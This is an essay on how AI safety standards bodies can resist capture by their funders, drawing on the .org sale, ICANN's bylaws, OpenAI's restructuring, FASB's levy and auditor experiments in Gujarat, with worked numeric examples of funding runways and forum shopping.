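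Both the seller and PIR were nonprofits. In 2002 the Internet Society won ICANN's competition to run .org by proposing to set up PIR, a wholly owned subsidiary, as the operator. PIR ran .org under a contract with ICANN and earned money from registrations, but it never owned the domain. In 2018 it took in nearly $95 million and passed more than $48 million to the Internet Society, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020).

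Under the deal, PIR would become a for-profit company and would owe $360 million on a loan that helped pay for its own purchase. The Internet Society would receive an endowment of about $1 billion. Supporters, including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors and a former chair of ICANN, argued that this would free the society from depending on a single business.

Many nonprofits that used .org were alarmed. ICANN had removed the limit on .org price rises less than five months earlier, and a company with investors and a large debt would have a strong reason to charge more. Ethos offered to keep increases to an average of 10% a year until 2027, but eight such increases would still more than double the price. Ethos also proposed a "Stewardship Council" that could veto some changes to policies on free expression and personal data, much like a guardian board with a narrow job.

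More than 800 organisations and 25,000 people signed a petition against the sale, according to a letter from US senators quoted in Barnley's *Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 4 other US senators write follow-up letter to ICANN*. In that letter, Warren (2020) and four colleagues told ICANN, for the second time in three months, that the sale would harm the public. Marc Rotenberg, a founding board member and former chair of PIR, called the secrecy around the deal "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020). Stoltz (2020), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued in a letter that PIR's conduct during the dispute already showed that it couldn't be trusted with .org.

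None of these objectors could force ICANN to do anything, but California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more authority over it. ICANN is a California public benefit corporation, and ICANN (2020) acknowledged in January that his office supervises it. On 15 April, the California Attorney General's *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (2020) urged ICANN to reject the deal. Becerra objected to the loan and to how little anyone knew about Ethos, its investors and its plans. He also promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits.

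ICANN's board had planned to decide two days later, but it took the item off the agenda, as Domain Name Wire reported, and agreed with PIR to extend the deadline to 4 May. On 30 April the board refused consent. It said .org would lose the protection of PIR's nonprofit status and get an untested council in exchange. It also said the loan would benefit the seller and investors, not .org's users, and that PIR might be unable to repay it if its forecasts were wrong.

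Ethos said the refusal set "a dangerous precedent". Critics disagreed about whether ICANN should have listened to a state official. One argued that doing so "undermines ICANN's independence". A reply in CircleID (2020) accepted that repeated government interventions would be harmful, but argued that ICANN could best avoid them by taking its public duties seriously.

### Which lock stopped it

The nonprofit status of PIR and the Internet Society did not bar the sale. Charity law usually allows a nonprofit to sell a business at a fair price if the money continues to serve its mission, and the Internet Society intended to keep the proceeds as an endowment. A British CIC's asset lock might have allowed the sale for the same reason. Either rule would have kept the billion dollars in nonprofit hands, but .org's users would still have had a new owner.

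Pennsylvania law might have provided a stronger lock, but it was never tested. PIR was a Pennsylvania corporation and needed a court's approval to become a for-profit company. ICANN refused before the court had ruled, but left PIR free to apply again if the court approved.

The formal obstacle was a clause in PIR's domain contracts that required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, though ICANN couldn't withhold approval unreasonably. ICANN's chair, Botterman (2020), told Cerf in *Ethos/PIR decision* that the board had used its rights under those contracts. The clause worked because ICANN was outside the deal and controlled something the buyer needed.

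The attorney general's influence is harder to measure, because ICANN had been asking PIR difficult questions since December and might have refused anyway. But the sudden postponement suggests that his letter mattered. Domain Name Wire thought that ICANN might have weighed fighting Ethos in court against fighting Becerra. Without the letter, a lawsuit from Ethos would have been the more obvious danger, and approving the sale would have been the easier way to avoid it.

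The most useful lesson for an AI standards body is to give an outsider supervised by a public authority the right to refuse a sale. An independent charity could own the certification mark and let the standards body use it under a licence that ends if control of the body changes. The charity would still have to be willing to use this right. ICANN's board took more than five months and about 30 briefings to reach its decision, under intense public pressure throughout.

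### UL's standards and UL's tests

Underwriters Laboratories, which began as the fire insurers' testing laboratory, chose instead to sell part of itself. It first divided its work between UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit that writes safety standards, and UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products. In April 2024 the nonprofit sold shares in UL Solutions on the New York Stock Exchange for about $946 million, but kept a class of shares with enough votes to control the company.

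The nonprofit kept the standards, so investors couldn't buy them. But the company kept the certification marks, so the part of UL that customers recognise now earns money for shareholders. The nonprofit is the largest shareholder, and its shares are worth more when manufacturers need more tests. Separating the two organisations therefore didn't remove the financial connection, though this doesn't show that UL's standards require unnecessary tests.

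### Influence after ownership

When a company gives up ownership of a project, other companies may become more willing to take part. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle examined this in *Igniting Innovation* (2024), a study of PyTorch, which is software for building and training AI models. Meta created PyTorch and had long let anyone use and modify it. In September 2022, Meta transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The code was open before and after the transfer, so the main change was who controlled the project.

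Yue and Nagle compared the change in contributions to PyTorch with trends in similar software whose control hadn't changed. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the projects equally, such as growing interest in AI. They found that Meta contributed less after the transfer and other companies contributed more. The increase came mainly from chip makers, whose products need to work well with PyTorch. Companies that mainly used PyTorch, such as app developers, showed no comparable increase.

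The result makes sense if chip makers had worried about investing in software that Meta could later steer towards its own needs. Users had less to lose, since they could already run the code for free. But the study covers only one transfer. Meta also announced 11,000 job cuts two months after it, which might explain part of the fall in Meta's contributions. The method also can't rule out that the AI boom helped PyTorch more than the software it was compared with.

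If the finding is right, Meta's transfer of ownership made PyTorch more neutral between companies and gave chip makers a larger part in developing it. The transfer didn't make PyTorch independent of the industry and wasn't meant to. Meta's engineers could stay on as maintainers because technical decisions remained with the people who were already making them.

Appia's members don't need to own a specification to influence it. They write the text in working groups, and Appia tells companies on its website that joining early is "the chance to influence the criteria while they are still taking form". Nemko Digital, a member that assesses AI systems for customers, made the same point when it joined. A month after the launch, OPAQUE (2026) announced that it had joined Appia and the Agentic AI Foundation to contribute its own work on verifying AI systems. These companies have useful knowledge,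 and an open licence will stop them from withdrawing it later, but they can still propose criteria that suit their products.

The host isn't responsible for judging the criteria either. Under the standard charter, the Joint Development Foundation normally checks only that a project respects its corporate purpose and policies, such as its nonprofit status, and otherwise leaves the project independent. Alder, Birch and Cedar could give every trademark, copyright and test question to a charity that can never sell them, and still vote for a threshold of 15 units, which would mean that none of the three had to test a model.

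## Mission locks

A *mission lock* makes it hard or impossible for a body's current controllers to change its purpose. Unlike an asset lock, it could give someone grounds to object when Alder, Birch and Cedar vote for a threshold that exempts all three.

A complete mission lock has four parts. A purpose clause in the founding documents states what the body is for. An amendment rule sets the vote needed to change that clause. An outsider must also consent to the change. Someone must have *standing*, the legal right to ask a court to enforce the clause.

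Many organisations have only the purpose clause. McDonnell and Rozenshtein criticise benefit corporations, companies that commit to public benefit as well as profit, for relying on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure. These do little to stop a company that uses public benefit as a pretext.

Requiring a larger majority for amendments only protects members from one another. If all of them want to drop an expensive safety duty, they can meet any threshold, so protecting the purpose from the members as a group requires making amendments subject to an outsider's consent.

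### ICANN's Empowered Community

Until October 2016, ICANN managed the internet's master lists of names and numbers under a contract with the US government, which could have given the work to someone else. ICANN adopted new bylaws to replace that check when the contract ended. Its mission is now in its *Fundamental Bylaws*, which the board can't change alone.

Three-quarters of the directors, or 12 of 16, must vote for an amendment. It then goes to the *Empowered Community*, a legal association of five groups. The groups represent internet address registries, managers of country domains such as .de, people and companies concerned with other domains such as .com, governments, and ordinary internet users. At least three groups must support the amendment and no more than one may object, so the users and the governments can together block an amendment that the other three groups support.

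ICANN's mission clause also prohibits it from acting outside its mission or regulating the content of websites. Anyone materially harmed by a breach can bring a case to an independent review panel, and courts can enforce the panel's binding decisions. The Empowered Community can also bring a case, and it can remove the whole board if four of its groups agree and no more than one objects.

A narrow mission helped ICANN refuse a sympathetic request in March 2022. After Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN answered that its mission did not extend to punishing countries or cutting off parts of the internet. If its mission had been to "promote a better internet", it would have had to argue about the war.

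In 2017 ICANN's Empowered Community approved its first change to a Fundamental Bylaw, which moved some complaints from one board committee to another. Nobody has yet used this approval procedure to stop a board determined to abandon the mission. It covers changes to the bylaws but not most decisions made under them. The proposed sale of .org, for example, didn't need a bylaw amendment, so the Empowered Community had no right to approve or reject it.

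### A share that carries only a veto

A *golden share* lets its holder veto certain decisions, whatever the other owners want. Governments used such shares in the 1980s to keep some control over companies they had privatised. In *steward-owned* companies, a nonprofit often holds the golden share so that the people running the business can't sell it or take its profits for themselves.

Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate work, adopted this design in 2018. Its two owners gave up their rights to sell the company and to take profits from it. They also gave a share to the nonprofit Purpose Foundation, which has only 1% of the votes and doesn't run the business, but can veto any attempt to restore those rights.

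Because the golden share pays no dividend, its holder would not gain financially if the company adopted a more profitable purpose. The holder also has no financial reason to monitor the company closely, and it may be reluctant to use its veto when the company is in trouble.

Such a lock can fail if the trustees who hold the veto choose not to use it, as happened at the news agency Reuters. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, a separate company received a single Founders Share, with a veto to protect the agency's independence, and no shareholder was supposed to control 15% or more. In 2008 the trustees waived that limit for the Thomson family, whose holding company took about 53% of the merged business. The trustees' chairman argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters couldn't survive. He may have been right, and the trustees kept their share in the new company.

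A nonprofit standards body usually has no shares, but it can still give an outsider a veto. The American Bar Association's model law for nonprofits allows founding documents to require a named outsider's written approval for amendments. The outsider could be a university, a consumer organisation or a public agency. McDonnell and Rozenshtein compare their idea of government-appointed directors at AI companies to a proposal to give bank regulators a golden share in the most important banks, though they note that the bank proposal is controversial.

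### When the state enforces a purpose

The directors of an American charity must use its assets for the purposes in its founding documents, and the state attorney general can sue them if they don't. Members of the public usually can't sue, because they have no special legal interest in the charity.

In many states a charity's directors can amend its purpose, but the property it already holds stays bound to the old one. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California charity wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor, and the attorney general objected. The charity's articles allowed other work for the sick, but the court found that it held its assets mainly to run a hospital and couldn't give up the hospital for clinics.

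The decision suggests the lock is strong but rigid, since the clinics might have helped more people. Courts can adapt a charitable purpose that has become impossible or impractical, but the directors have to ask them to, and a better use for the money is not normally a sufficient reason.

Enforcement also depends on how many staff the attorney general has. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott et al., 2016) reports about 355 full-time-equivalent staff in charity offices across the United States. An obscure AI standards body could drift from its purpose for years before any of them looked at it. This kind of enforcement is also designed for charities. A trade association like the Frontier Model Forum exists to serve its members' common interest, so an attorney general would have little reason to object when it does so.

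### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 was the largest test of charitable purpose in the AI industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its founding certificate committed it to developing AI for the public benefit, seeking to open-source its technology "when applicable", and not serving anyone's private gain. A later version dropped the sentence about open source and gave the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The directors could make that change without outside approval.

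In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a benefit corporation that its nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. More than thirty people, including former employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop this. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

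The attorneys general allowed a revised plan in October 2025. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed an agreement with the company. Their main conditions were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the foundation. On safety and security, its directors must consider only that mission, not the investors' financial interests.
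- The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on the board.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes in governance.

The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if their value rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI said the result strengthened its mission and created one of the best-funded charities in history. Bonta said his office had secured protection for charitable assets and safety, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

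Critics questioned both the foundation's control over the company and the financial terms. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen doubted that the foundation would stand up to the company. At first, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they might have to overrule their own decisions. OpenAI had previously capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Removing the caps meant that the nonprofit gave up most of the gains if the company became extraordinarily profitable.

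Fried and Reiter worry about the foundation for the opposite reason. They argue that OpenAI tried to curb its guardians in 2025, but that its origins as a nonprofit under two states' supervision made this difficult, so they think the risk of "double trouble" remains. They also note that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not deliberately choose this kind of guardian at the start, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with it.

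The lock did more than McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected. In 2024 they predicted that benefit-corporation status would be "a fig leaf" if OpenAI gave up its nonprofit form. But the attorneys general attached rights of control to that status, and probably stopped the company from leaving the nonprofit's control altogether. Without the attorneys general, the directors would have decided how much of their own organisation's power to give up while investors pressed them to restructure.

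But the purpose of benefiting "all of humanity" left most details open, such as whether a charity should own 26% or 40% of a company, or how many directors may sit on two boards. The attorneys general had to negotiate those points, and the public can't easily enforce the result if future attorneys general lose interest.

### Who can rewrite the AI charters

Newer AI standards bodies also need an outsider's consent to amend their charters, but the outsider is usually the host foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Financial Services Open Source AI Fund*, an agreement for members of one of its directed funds, lets the fund's governing board amend the charter "with the approval of the LF". *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, also from the Linux Foundation, has the same rule. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a directed fund too, so its charter probably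 has a similar rule.

The charters of such funds commonly require a two-thirds vote of the whole board to change a fund's purpose. On AAIF's nine-seat board that would be six votes, so six of the eight Platinum directors could make the change without the Gold members' director, though they would still need the Linux Foundation's approval.

As an outside body, the Linux Foundation could refuse a change that favoured one company or endangered its tax status. It is less likely to oppose the members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) as a group, because those companies also belong to the Linux Foundation and pay it fees. According to AAIF, companies must join the Linux Foundation before they can join AAIF.

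The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) also has a very broad stated aim, which is to advance "the public interest in agentic AI innovation". This could mean innovation that serves the public, or just more innovation, on the assumption that the public wants it. A board could use this wording to defend either a strict security rule or its repeal.

A steering committee runs Appia. At Overture Maps, a mapping project with the same host, each steering member appoints one person to the steering committee, according to the Joint Development Foundation's *Membership Agreement* for the project. If Appia does the same, and requires the same three-quarters majority for amendments that C2PA requires to close itself down, six companies on a committee of eight could rewrite Appia's purpose. The host's narrow review would probably not stop them.

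Appia's steering committee may not even need an amendment to change the organisation's role, because the Appia Foundation has let the committee decide whether Appia will develop or own certification schemes as well as write criteria for them. Owning a scheme would give Appia's members much more influence over who passes. Appia also plans an advisory board with people from universities, government and civil society. The board would become part of a mission lock if changes of purpose required its consent and the steering committee couldn't dismiss the board's members.

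### Two purpose clauses

An outsider can only protect a purpose that is clear enough to break. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar write this clause for their standards body:

> The body exists to promote the safe and beneficial development of artificial intelligence.

They then set the testing threshold at 15 units again, and a consumer group sues them. The companies reply that tests delay useful medical products and that their own checks are good enough. A judge would struggle to find a breach, because almost any decision promotes development that someone considers safe and beneficial. The companies will never need to amend the clause, because it forbids almost nothing.

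A frustrated consumer group might propose this clause instead:

> The body shall use its 400 multiple-choice biology questions to test every text model trained with more than 6 units of computation, and shall certify only models that score below 50%.

Now a judge can easily see that a threshold of 15 units breaks the rule. But the clause could be useless within two years. Developers may find ways to build equally capable models with 5 units. The test questions may leak into training data, and a model that can order laboratory supplies could be dangerous even if it answers them badly. Alder could then use a lock meant to protect the public to oppose a better test, by arguing that the new test falls outside the body's purpose.

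The Model Context Protocol shows how fast technical details can change. Its July 2026 version removed the sessions that many remote servers had relied on, a change the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) called the largest since the protocol's launch. If AAIF's founders had written sessions into its purpose in December 2025, they would have had to amend it in less than eight months.

AsyncAPI, a project that writes specifications for how programs exchange messages, avoids this problem by keeping its plans out of its charter. The charter commits the project to open-source, vendor-neutral specifications and tools, but leaves its vision and strategy to a roadmap on its website, so the developers can change direction without changing the mission. A safety body would need a stronger commitment, because vendor neutrality only protects companies from one another.

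Such a commitment should first state whom it is meant to benefit. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of Appia's launch, Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, spoke of people whose loans, schools and jobs depend on AI systems, while the foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, spoke of helping organisations reduce complexity and costs. These aims conflict when a better test costs more, and a purpose clause can settle in advance whose interests come first.

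| Subject | Worth locking | Better left to ordinary drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | People whom AI systems may harm, including those who are neither members nor customers | Which groups to consult on a particular standard |
| Openness | Free public access to criteria, decisions and reasons | Which test questions to keep secret, and for how long |
| Private benefit | No special exemptions, prices or transfers of property for members | The normal level of fees |
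| Testing | A duty to publish evidence before weakening a test | Methods, thresholds and types of model |

Openness needs particularly careful wording. A clause that required the body to publish everything would also force it to publish its secret test questions.

These terms would still let Alder, Birch and Cedar set a threshold of 15 units, because thresholds have to change as the technology does. But if an earlier standard had set it at 6, they would first have to publish evidence that the change protects people outside the industry. An outsider with standing could ask a court to suspend the new threshold until they published it. Judges can tell whether a body has published any evidence, even though they are badly placed to choose between 6 and 15.

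## Who pays, and what happens when they stop

Members with no formal control over a standards body can still influence it through its budget. Although a court can order the body to publish its evidence, it can't order members to renew their subscriptions. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have no seats or votes but each pay $1 million a year. The drafters propose a testing threshold of 6 units, which would be expensive for Birch and Cedar to meet. Birch's representative then mentions to the director that the company is reviewing its outside spending, a remark that few charters would forbid.

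Often no member needs to threaten to stop paying. The director knows how many salaries each payment covers, and may nudge the drafters towards 9 units, which would spare Birch, before Birch has read the draft. An outsider searching the minutes would find no threat, and the director might sincerely believe that 9 was the better number.

Members can also pay for particular work, which lets them help choose the body's subjects even if every text it publishes is fair. If Cedar offers $1.5 million for a standard on labelling AI-generated images, and nobody offers money for a test on biological weapons, the body will hire people who know about images.

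### How long the money lasts

One measure of a body's exposure is its *runway*, the time it can keep working after it loses some of its income:

> runway = reserves ÷ (yearly cost − remaining income)

Suppose a body costs $10 million a year to run, has $4 million in reserve and collects $1 million a year from each of its ten members. If two members leave, its income falls to $8 million a year, and its reserve can cover the $2 million shortfall for two years.

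| Members who leave | Yearly gap | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 4 years |
| 2 | $2 million | 2 years |
| 4 | $4 million | 1 year |
| 8 | $8 million | 6 months |

Two years may not be enough to finish the standard that drove the members away, since the average European standard takes six. If donors earmarked $1.5 million of the reserve for a single project, the $2.5 million left for everything else lasts only 15 months. The director could double the original runway to four years by cutting annual costs by $1 million, but would probably have to dismiss some of the people writing the standard. The formula also doesn't count the engineers Birch and Cedar used to lend for free.

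The IFRS Foundation, for example, had income of £66 million and a surplus of £1.7 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026), so it spent roughly £64 million. Accounting Today's *IFRS highlights cut costs, new standards in annual report* put its reserves at £49.2 million. If every payer stopped at once, the foundation could run for about nine months, assuming it could spend all its reserves. If its annual income fell by £10 million, it could run for nearly six years. Even that may be optimistic, because the IFRS Foundation (2026) attributed part of its 2025 result to the timing of some countries' contributions and to spending it had put off until 2026. It has acknowledged that it needs a new funding model.

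### Where else the money can come from

| Source | Who can cut it off | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership dues | Members, at each renewal | Members often bring expertise too | The largest payers can leave together |
| Certification fees | Firms that want the mark | Income grows as more people use the standard | An easier test attracts more applicants |
| Public grants | Ministers and legislators | The firms under test don't pay | Governments change their priorities |
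| Endowment | Nobody, once the donor has paid | The body can survive any member's departure | It takes a very large gift |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature or a supervising agency | Firms can't punish the body by leaving | It needs a law |

AI bodies usually rely on dues, and a few large payers often matter most. A Platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, pays $350,000. The Matrix.org Foundation's shortage of money shows that even guardians with strong legal powers may have to worry about a single supporter.

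A body funded by certification fees relies on customers instead of members for money, which doesn't necessarily make it stricter. Credit rating agencies have the same problem when the companies they rate pay them. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared one such agency with one that investors pay, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-funded agency had more business at stake.

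Public funding can also end quickly. Companies worldwide use a catalogue of software security flaws run by MITRE, an American nonprofit. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal contract for the catalogue would run out the next day. The government extended the contract at the last moment.

An endowment avoids all of these problems, but it has to be large. If a body can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, it needs $250 million to replace $10 million in dues. Replacing only the $2 million from Birch and Cedar would take $50 million. The Internet Society wanted this kind of security when it tried to sell the operator of .org to fund an endowment of about $1 billion. At 4%, that would have produced $40 million a year, less than the operator had paid the society in 2018.

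Few donors outside the AI industry could endow a new safety body on this scale. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they endowed a safety body with Anthropic shares, the body would lose money whenever one of its findings lowered the share price, unless its trustees sold the shares. Even after a sale, the body would owe its existence to one developer's founders, although they could no longer take the money back.

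### A compulsory fee for accounting standards

Funding for American accounting standards moved from voluntary contributions to a levy. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules US companies follow in reporting their profits and debts. For its first thirty years it relied on publication sales and donations. According to the SEC Historical Society, most of the donations came from accountants and much of the rest from companies that had to follow the rules, while the investors who used the accounts gave very little.

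Cheney reported in *No more donations* that donations to FASB's parent foundation fell from $6.6 million in 2001 to $5.3 million in 2002. Donors don't seem to have been punishing FASB for its decisions. Arthur Andersen, one of its five largest donors, had collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the accountants' professional association withheld about $700,000, partly because it thought FASB had enough in reserve. A healthy reserve can therefore give donors a reason to stop paying. The foundation earned far more from publications ($13.6 million) than from donations, but it still had to take $3.75 million from its reserves in 2002.

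FASB had faced stronger pressure in the 1990s. In 1994 it dropped a plan to make companies deduct the value of employees' stock options from their profits and settled for a weaker rule, after companies campaigned against the plan and the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn it. In 1996 an association of finance executives proposed changes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, saw as an attempt to put FASB's parent foundation under companies' control. The SEC's chair, Arthur Levitt, threatened to withdraw official recognition of FASB's standards unless a majority of the foundation's trustees represented the public interest. The foundation changed its board that July.

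Congress replaced the donations with a levy in section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The U.S. Code (*15 USC 7219*) gives the purpose as "an independent, stable source of funding". Each year the foundation's trustees approve a budget and the SEC reviews it. Public companies then pay a share based on their market value. The levy can't exceed the budget expenses that the law allows FASB to recover. FASB may earn money in other ways, such as selling publications, only if the SEC believes this won't endanger FASB's actual or perceived independence.

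The SEC (2003) approved the first fee after the foundation said it would accept no contributions from the accounting profession. The foundation gave the same assurance more than twenty years later, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025).

In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million in fees to fund FASB, according to CFO Dive, or just under $5,000 each on average. A company can avoid the fee only by leaving the public markets, and FASB would lose little revenue if one did. An AI levy to raise $10 million from six frontier developers would be much more concentrated, at about $1.67 million each. Legislators could spread the levy more widely by also charging companies that build products on those developers' models.

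### Lobbying after the levy

FASB took up stock options again in 2004, with the levy in place, and this time required companies to deduct them. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to block most of the rule, but the Senate did not pass it. The levy may have helped FASB hold firm, but the Enron scandal had also changed public opinion, and hundreds of companies had already started deducting options voluntarily.

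At a hearing in March 2009, members of Congress told FASB's chairman that they would legislate if FASB didn't relax its rules on valuing assets at market prices. FASB relaxed them about three weeks later. Banks couldn't threaten to stop contributing, because section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made the fees that fund FASB mandatory, but they could lobby Congress, which had passed that law.

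*Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) discusses companies' attempts to control the standard-setter separately from their lobbying over individual standards. A levy is better suited to addressing attempts at control than lobbying over individual standards. Researchers would struggle to measure the levy's effect precisely, because Congress imposed it on every public company at once and created a new audit regulator in the same law.

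The donors could also regain influence through a partner organization. Fifty days after the Act passed, FASB agreed to work towards joint standards with the International Accounting Standards Board. *The Spirit of Accounting*, an opinion column in Accounting Today, complained that American companies and accounting firms supplied most of the international board's money.

A levy also makes a body dependent on the government agency that approves it. The SEC cut the audit regulator's levy by 18.4% for 2026, and some observers thought it wanted to weaken the regulator's enforcement. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the SEC wanted the audit regulator to do "less with less", but saw FASB's own 11% cut as ordinary cost-saving. FASB's levy covers only a little over half of its $55.3 million budget for 2026, so its other income gives it some protection.

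### Auditors in Gujarat

Experiments have produced better evidence on paying auditors than on paying standards bodies. Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off dishonest ones, and didn't let a firm audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking all the required samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

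Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and changed the arrangements for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
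- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the normal variation between plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

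The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the central pool. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

Adding inspections without these changes achieved less. In a separate part of the project, a team of retired officials roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports preliminary results, found that inspectors cited more violations but pollution didn't fall significantly.

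Writing a standard is only partly like auditing. An engineer can check an audit by measuring a chimney's smoke again, but nobody can check in the same way whether 6 or 15 units was the right threshold. A standards body could pay drafters extra for accuracy only if it already knew the right answer. It also writes one text for everyone, so it can't assign its drafters to companies at random. The results apply more directly to the laboratories that test AI models against a standard.

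The money in Gujarat's central pool was raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether the plants would have kept paying into a pool that funded stricter audits. An AI body that relied on voluntary contributions would face the risk that contributors would stop paying if its audits became stricter.

### Paying for AI safety tests

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, both writes the AILuminate safety benchmark and publishes the results. Its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose staff helped to develop the benchmark. Version 1.0, from December 2024, used prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and suicide, and graded each model's answers from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons kept half of the 24,000 prompts private.

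The first results did not obviously favour members. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the middle grade, "good", and no model received "excellent". OLMo, a research model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, received "poor", but its developers had not prioritised safety in its design.

MLCommons defined most grades by comparison with a reference based on existing open models, so a "good" model gave roughly as many unsafe answers as the reference. This treats developers alike, but a hospital can learn from the grade only how a model compares with others, not whether it is safe enough to use. MLCommons could set an absolute standard, but if every member's model failed it, MLCommons would still have to ask those members for fees and engineers the following year.

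*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible solution. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The paper argues that a laboratory should not pay its own evaluators directly, and proposes a pooled fund run by a small independent body. This body would also judge laboratories' public answers about who can stop a dangerous project.

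The paper's term sheet, published in October 2026, gives the body five to seven members and bars the organisations that the body judges from holding a seat. Laboratories and large investors would pay into a shared pool, with no contributor supplying more than 20% of it. They would commit two years' funding before the body published its first judgement. Members would draw their pay from the pool and serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member.

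If this body cost $10 million a year and already held the two years' funding in cash, it would have $20 million in reserve. If one contributor at the 20% limit left, the reserve could cover the missing $2 million a year for ten years. If all the contributors left, it would last two years. The cap therefore protects the body well against the withdrawal of one laboratory but much less against the withdrawal of the whole industry, because five laboratories could supply all the money. A promise of two years' funding would be weaker than cash, since a contributor might refuse to pay the second instalment.

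Rosenbacke and colleagues call the contributions a levy, but only "participating" organisations would pay, so they would work more like dues. They accept that a contract binds laboratories least when it matters most, and that lasting oversight will need a law. They stress that their proposed body would not write standards, but its funding rules could suit one that does, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would rely on industry money. The rule on removing members has the same weakness as a self-appointed guardian board. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose.

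### Choosing the most lenient body that people still trust

A body with secure funding can still lose applicants to a more lenient rival. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the sponsor of a product or technology chooses who will certify it. In the model, the sponsor picks the most lenient body whose approval will still persuade users.

In the basic model, a technology is worth *a* + *b* + *c* to its users. Everyone knows *a*, the apparent strength of the proposal. Only the certifying body can discover *b*, its hidden quality. The sponsor chooses *c*, the concessions it makes to users, such as free patent licences. The body approves the technology if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the body gives that profit. A body with an *α* of zero considers only the users, and a higher *α* makes it more lenient.

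Suppose hospitals are deciding whether to buy a model from Alder. Its models have a poor record, so *a* is −2. The hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from −6 to +6, and Alder makes no concessions. Alder can choose among three bodies:

| Body | Approves if hidden quality is at least | Chance of approval | Average value of an approved model to a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | +2 | One in three | +2 |
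| Lenient | −2 | Two in three | 0 |
| Approves everything | −6 | Certain | −2 |

Hospitals ignore the last body's approval because the models it approves have negative value on average. The lenient body's approval is just enough to convince them, so Alder chooses that body, which doubles its chance of success compared with the strict one. Half of the models the lenient body approves would still leave a hospital worse off than buying nothing. If Alder's record were worse, at −4, the lenient body's approval would not convince hospitals either, and Alder would have to go to the strict body. Sponsors with weaker proposals therefore need more credible certifiers, and usually have to make larger concessions too.

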